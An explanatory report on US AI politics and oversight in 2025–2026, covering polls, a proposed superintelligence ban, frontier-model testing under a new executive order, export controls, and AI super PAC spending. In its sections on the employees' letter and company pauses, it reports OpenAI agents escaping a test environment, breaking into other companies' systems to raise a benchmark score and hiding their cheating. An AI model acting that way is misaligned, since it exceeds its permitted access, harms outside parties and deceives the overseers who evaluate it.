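| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether superintelligence "shouldn't be developed until it's provably safe and controllable" | 64 percent agreed, and 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Which of two opposing statements about AI they preferred | More than 80 percent chose human oversight |
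| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 US adults | Whether they worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", and about its use of electricity | 71 percent and 61 percent |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | How the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel | 50 percent were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent more excited than concerned |

FLI's results need careful reading. Few people will say they want an unsafe technology, so a question about building something before it is "provably safe" invites agreement. Paired statements have a similar weakness when one describes reckless development. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5 percent figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 95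 percent would include people with no opinion and people who want only modest rules.

Independent pollsters also find broad support for caution. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. This support predates the policy shift. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82 percent of American adults said AI development should go slowly and deliberately.

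People can support a ban on superintelligence without thinking about it often. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Many voters in 2026 first encountered AI as a political issue when a company wanted to build a data center near them.

The campaigners disagree about whether to join forces with these voters, and FLI does so openly. In January 2026 it invited about 90 people to a private meeting in New Orleans, where union representatives and progressive organizers sat with church leaders and Trump supporters, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They agreed on principles that included keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. ControlAI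 refuses to support moratoriums on data centers because they do not address extinction. It prefers having fewer allies who want exactly the right law. FLI's approach is more likely to win votes in Congress, but some of those votes may go to laws about chatbots or electricity bills.

### The employees' letter

In the summer of 2026 some warnings came from the AI companies themselves. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

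A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on its first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. Signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

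Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were mainly worried about automated AI research, in which models increasingly do the work of building their successors. A company that paused alone would expect its rivals to overtake it, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to stop. Tools that let companies and governments check on one another could remove that reason.

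The letter's signers are asking for much less than a ban, and most of them work for companies that are trying to build the superintelligence FLI wants to prohibit. OpenAI endorsed the idea but said only that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, had taken a position between the signers' request and a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the nonprofit thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

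The letter made the campaigners harder to dismiss. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. By August, more than a thousand people who build AI systems, including several of the people in charge, had said publicly that they might need a way to slow down and did not have one. Some company leaders called for a slowdown that autumn.

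### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, that they wanted to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating.

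The bill goes well beyond FLI's statement. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence permanently;
- pause all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models;
- have that agency monitor frontier systems throughout their development, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
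- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The ban omits FLI's two conditions, so even if all scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, developers would still need Congress to change the law. The pause, unlike the ban, would end when the agency was ready. A hostile president could presumably prolong the pause by leaving the agency without staff or rules.

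Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support Sanders' bill would get. The bill, like the preemption bills, will lapse in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but few of them have endorsed a ban, and Trump could veto one.

### Objections and replies

The bill's weakest part is its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. FLI's press release defines the term more narrowly, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Leading models already match most people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing, so the bill might ban products already on sale. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

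Supporters could answer that a narrow definition would be worse, because a developer could argue that each new model fell just short of it until one could no longer be stopped. That is a good reason for a regulator to set low thresholds, but a law that sends people to prison needs a clearer definition, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not make clear what they forbid. A ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, may be easier to defend because it is narrower. By November Casar was calling such a ban a priority for the next Congress. FLI had asked governments in September to make companies limit the practice, and the employees' letter had raised nearly the same concern. But developers already use AI to write much of their code, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

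Verification is a problem for any ban, because a country that stopped would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. The summary of the bill mentions export controls and alliances but no method of inspection. ControlAI points to the inspections and sanctions that governments use against the spread of nuclear weapons. In their book, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. That limit is thousands of times below what frontier training uses. They set it so low because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, but it would also put many university laboratories and small companies under inspection. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would be a start, though only for exported chips. The employees were asking for work on verification, which would be useful even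 without a ban.

Some people who share the campaigners' fears worry that blunt talk of extinction will alienate officials. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when the White House wrote its action plan, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarized the field, so officials see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. In Britain, about half the lawmakers who heard ControlAI's message "without mincing words" supported it, which is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about blunt talk. This approach faces a harder test in Washington because the administration has already taken a side.

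In spring 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The man accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. An organization can't control everyone who joins an open chat server, but people who say that a company may soon kill everyone have a particular duty to rule out violence. PauseAI has done so, condemning the attack "unequivocally" and saying it will not work with groups that it expects to foster violence.

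A mass movement may also drift away from its purpose. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Another commenter relayed the concern that AI companies might turn public anger into rules that shut out their rivals while continuing their own research in the name of safety. There is arguably a precedent in the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads but which may have ended up helping them suppress competition. Da Rui replied that a clear demand and trained local organizers make a movement harder to capture. That may help, but with a few hundred marchers and a budget of $600,000 over three years, PauseAI would not have much say in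 how Congress wrote the final text.

### The campaign on autonomous weapons

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is older and more international than the campaigns against superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and is now a coalition of more than 250 organizations. It seeks rules on a class of weapon, a more specific demand than the superintelligence campaigners make, and appeals to the law of war and the idea that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Its main audience is diplomats. It has helped persuade more than 160 governments to vote for UN resolutions, far more than any campaign on superintelligence has, but the Geneva conference of November 2026 still refused a clear mandate to negotiate.

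The public also leans toward the campaign's position. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 48 percent of Americans said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, and 24 percent said it should be allowed to. But the campaign has never depended on marches or hundreds of thousands of messages to Congress, so it had no large American following to lose to campaigns against superintelligence.

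Some of the same people work on both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Russell appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 FLI film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International signed the superintelligence statement. FLI still works on weapons. Its *Media room* records a September 2026 forum in New York, sponsored by FLI, six governments and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin that November. FLI's American advertising, however, is about jobs, children and human dignity, and does not mention its work on weapons.

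AI workers paid more attention to military uses of AI in 2026 because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Almost as many people signed it as signed "Pacing the Frontier" a few months later, but it had less effect on company policy. OpenAI's leaders backed the call in "Pacing the Frontier" for tools to slow AI development, which did not yet require them to give up anything, but they had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes.

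## The federal government returns to frontier model testing in 2026

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration relied mostly on voluntary tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to oversee frontier AI. The administration became much more involved after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

### The test results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model for itself and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), so anyone who suspects that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to sell as marketing can consult an outside assessment.

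The institute first used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a hacker must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. The institute also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control. It would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

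In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

The first network was small and weakly defended, so the tests did not show that the model could break into a well-run bank. But officials in Washington now had a measurement from a friendly government, whereas earlier warnings about frontier AI had mostly been forecasts. The success rate had also doubled in about a month.

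CAISI acted first. On 5 May it announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from five leading American developers, if they cooperated.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed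 on 2 June allows up to 30 days. According to Just Security, the White House also inserted a clause ruling out any mandate, although the draft had not contained a mandate.

In section 1 of the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump praises his administration for cutting constraints on AI developers and again names "global AI dominance" as a goal. Section 2 gave the Pentagon and other agencies 30 days to make cyber defense a priority. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July, about two weeks late.

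Section 3, which covers frontier models, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives them 60 days to write classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities". These agencies choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. They must consult NIST, which houses CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI.

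The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government select together. The period ends when the first partners get the model, although people often describe it as 30 days before public release. Partners may get the model weeks before the public does, so officials could have it for more than a month before launch. However, 30 days is a maximum, and the order doesn't prevent a company from offering only two days.

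Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If a model does badly in the tests, officials can ask its developer to wait or to fix the problem, but the order does not empower them to require either. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

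Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI, including unlawful access to data by AI agents. The main computer crime law generally requires intent, so it would be hard to use against a developer whose agents broke into a computer system by accident.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict access to two frontier models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. (Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking.) The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

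The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It adds that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the company's general point is sound, since nobody has yet built a model that resists every jailbreak.

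The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export, which the Commerce Department had never done before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts the letter with the administration's decision a year earlier to drop the diffusion rule as a burden on American innovation.

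Lutnick allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious uses of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

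OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary "in name only" because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

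Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement involuntary licensing and says nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get a license. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding who could use new models, but a White House official denied giving approvals.

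The critics who call this licensing are mostly right about the effect. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, held back models because officials wanted them to. They may even have had fewer protections than license applicants, who normally know the criteria and can appeal a refusal, because there was no published standard for them to meet.

### The unpublished framework

A framework with clear rules might have answered that complaint. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went over it with companies three days later. AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. The White House did not confirm who would take part or whether anyone had agreed to submit a model, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*.

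The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House nevertheless decided not to publish. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the White House would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. There is a decent case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold and a hostile government could learn what American testers look for. It is much harder to see why procedural details, such as how long a review takes or who chooses the trusted partners, should be secret.

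More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers of open models arguably need the rules most, because they can't recall a model after release. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

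CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. The White House does not appear to have released it since. By early December, the United States had a finished system for reviewing frontier models, but outsiders could not tell which models it had covered or whether any had failed.

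### Comparison with the 2023 order

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Public threshold of 10^26 training operations | Secret threshold based on hacking ability |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Duty to report | Yes, on training plans, security and test results | None |
| Who tests | Developers, who send results to the government | The government, on classified benchmarks, if developers agree |
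| After a bad result | No power to block a release | No power to block a release |

As written, the 2026 order is much weaker than the 2023 order on loss of control. It mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons, and it does not require companies to disclose that they are training a larger model. Its main advantage is that government experts test the model themselves. Under the 2023 order, officials depended largely on what companies chose to look for, apart from voluntary tests at the AI Safety Institute.

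In practice, the Trump administration intervened more forcefully than Biden's had. Biden's officials collected reports and never made a company withdraw a model. The Center for American Progress considers the 2023 requirements small compared with the system Trump has assembled. This comparison holds for the export controls, which did not depend on the June order.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) disagrees with those who see a reversal, noting that Trump rejected anything like the Food and Drug Administration while building the benchmark that such an agency would need.

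The order looks more like a narrow policy on cyber threats than a reversal of the 2025 shift. The administration kept its goal of dominance and objection to binding rules, and added one danger to the short list it takes seriously. But it abandoned the assumption that the government should not delay a frontier model. A later administration could use the same benchmarks and staff to test for other dangers.

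The new framework is narrower than CAISI's work, because CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test for biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. But the White House gave the decisions about covered models to the NSA, an intelligence agency. The NSA has the right expertise, but it also has its own uses for software that finds weaknesses in other people's computers. This gives it a reason to want early access to a dangerous model, and that reason has little to do with whether the public should get the model.

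### Company leaders ask for more

The June order deals with models that a company is about to release, but some of the most alarming events of the next few months involved models still inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

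A second, larger pause followed when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. No law required either pause. The pauses showed that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without obvious harm to its business. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, though a pause of several months would be a harder test.

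In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, some weeks after employees across the industry had asked for tools to make one possible. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Later that month, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that the companies would regulate themselves.

In November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and it would let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to examine it first. Neither the 2023 order nor the 2026 one attempted such a waiting period. Amodei opposes a general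 pause, so his plan is far milder than a ban on superintelligence.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a start-up could, but who would have to wait depends on how Congress defined "a much stronger model". If it meant stronger than the developer's own last model, a company trying to catch up would have to wait as often as the leaders. If it meant stronger than any model yet built, only the leaders would have to wait, and Amodei would mostly be asking Congress to slow down Anthropic and its closest rivals.

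The charge also applies to the administration's own framework. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the market-minded research group ICLE, warned on the day Trump signed the order that classified benchmarks could favor established companies. Two months later, officials showed the finished rules to those companies and withheld them from most others. A public statute would at least let small developers read the rules. In its June statement, Anthropic asked for such a statute and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

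### Why military AI was different

The administration changed its policy on frontier models because of national security, the same reason it gives for resisting limits on autonomous weapons. Criminals or a foreign government could use a model like Mythos against American hospitals, banks and power companies, and having the best model in the world would not make those targets any safer. Testing a model before release helps protect them. But the administration sees autonomous weapons mainly as something American forces need more of than their enemies have, so it believes a limit would make the country less safe.

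The testing framework also gives officials two things the government wanted, early access to the strongest hacking tools and a say in who else receives them. An autonomous weapons treaty would offer the Pentagon no comparable benefit unless it also restrained Russia and China, and the administration does not trust either to comply.

Testing was also much easier to arrange than arms control. Trump could start it with his signature, and he needed cooperation from a handful of American companies that all depend on the government's goodwill. Arms control needs the consent of rival governments, and Russia can block it in Geneva whatever the US decides.

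Public evidence may also have mattered, because published results showed that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. Nobody publishes how often a drone's software picks the wrong target, and the Pentagon has cut the office that would check. A serious accident with an autonomous weapon might change officials' minds as Mythos did, but they could respond by ordering better domestic testing, as they did for frontier models, without reconsidering a treaty.

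## AI super PACs and the 2026 elections

Trump's testing order let frontier developers refuse testing, and only Congress could make it compulsory. In 2026, two rival networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections for the next Congress. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Both networks drew money from people in the AI industry but wanted different things from the lawmakers they helped.

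### Leading the Future

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network also works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

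The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But its filings showed only about $50 million in donations when Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* appeared in April 2026. Donors may not yet have paid everything they had promised.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws as such, and it supports the final, weaker version of New York's RAISE Act.

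### Public First and the conditions on Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. It is built around a nonprofit, Public First Action, led by Brad Carson, one of the advocates who had welcomed the White House's action plan. The nonprofit works with three super PACs: Public First, which is bipartisan; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats. By the end of June 2026, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

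Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". In April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions, Anthropic disclosed that it had forbidden the group to use the money to influence federal elections. Most journalists had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave the group another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

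Under this condition, Public First Action could still praise a politician in an advertisement about policy. It told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Anthropic's money may also have made room for other donors' political spending. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind must spend less than half its money on political activity. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend nearly as much from other donors on elections.

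The nonprofit does not name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the election money came from the AI industry. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had contributed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network.

In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Leading the Future does not ask for anything that strong. But Carson accepts that Congress could override state laws if it adopted a "comprehensive federal approach". The networks therefore disagree more about what a national standard must contain than about whether there should be one.

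### The method they copied from crypto

Both networks followed Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised far more money than most candidates could. It spent some of the money supporting friendly members of both parties and the rest opposing a few critics as a warning to others. In Ohio it spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, and took credit when he lost. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, in 2025.

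A super PAC can't afford to fight every critic, but it may not have to if what happens to one lawmaker frightens the others. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, as saying that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

The AI industry was divided, a difficulty that crypto companies mostly did not have. A lawmaker threatened by Leading the Future could hope for help from Public First. White House adviser David Sacks backed another group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

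### The race for New York's 12th District

Leading the Future singled out Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and pushed for its stricter version. By 19 February the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

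Reported totals for the race vary widely, partly because super PACs kept spending until the vote and reported some of that spending afterward. Just before the primary, NPR's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported a total of more than $15 million. By mid-July, the updated story (WYSU, 2026) reported more than $29 million from AI and technology groups.

Counts also differ in which groups they include. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* follows a selected list of committees. Sledge counted only the two main networks and got $21.3 million, while Rogelberg's $27 million covers "pro-safety" super PACs more broadly. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* gave another pair of figures on the day of the vote.

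| Date of count | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| 23 June, primary day | Over $7 million | $10 million | The New Republic |
| 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | Rogelberg |
| 5 November | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | Stan |

The later counts all show roughly $8 million spent against Bores and differ mainly in the amount spent to support him. In all of them, more AI money supported him than opposed him, so it is misleading to say that the AI industry simply outspent a critic.

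Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, with 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 in the unofficial count, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided $10 million in support. Lasher was expected to win, according to Rogelberg.

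City & State (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent about $8 million, and the congressional nominee still agreed with Bores on much of AI policy. Public First had spent more and its preferred candidate lost, though it could expect Lasher to vote for many of the same policies.

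Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said instead that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores famous, but Public First and its allies were spending millions to support him over the same months, which could explain his rise just as well.

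The attacks could still discourage other lawmakers, whatever their effect on Bores's race. A state legislator considering a strict AI bill now knows that it might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate on the same day Bores lost.

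### Advertisements that left out AI

Most voters who saw the networks' advertisements would not have learned from them that AI companies cared about the election. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races by early November, but that their advertisements "largely avoided" AI. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found advertisements that praised a "MAGA warrior" or discussed defeating China without mentioning AI. Names such as Jobs and Democracy did not help voters identify the donors.

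Some of the spending was even harder to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Other groups did campaign openly on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, did the same to Republicans in four states. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living.

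Military AI does not seem to have been an issue in any competitive race, even though the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic that same year. Anthropic's July list of policies did not mention autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The nearest connection was Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who in June proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups skeptical of AI had spent more than $1 million supporting her. Those groups would have had reason to support her even without the proposal. Neither network made military AI part of its public case, so no large donor was asking candidates to take a position on it.

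### The results in November

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to Stan. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Few of the candidates whom either network supported had lost by early July, but both networks often backed incumbents or favorites who would probably have won anyway. Of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

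Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, separates these safe seats from competitive ones. In *Election results*, she calls a race competitive if independent forecasters rate it a toss-up or say it only leans toward one party. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

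AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to those races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

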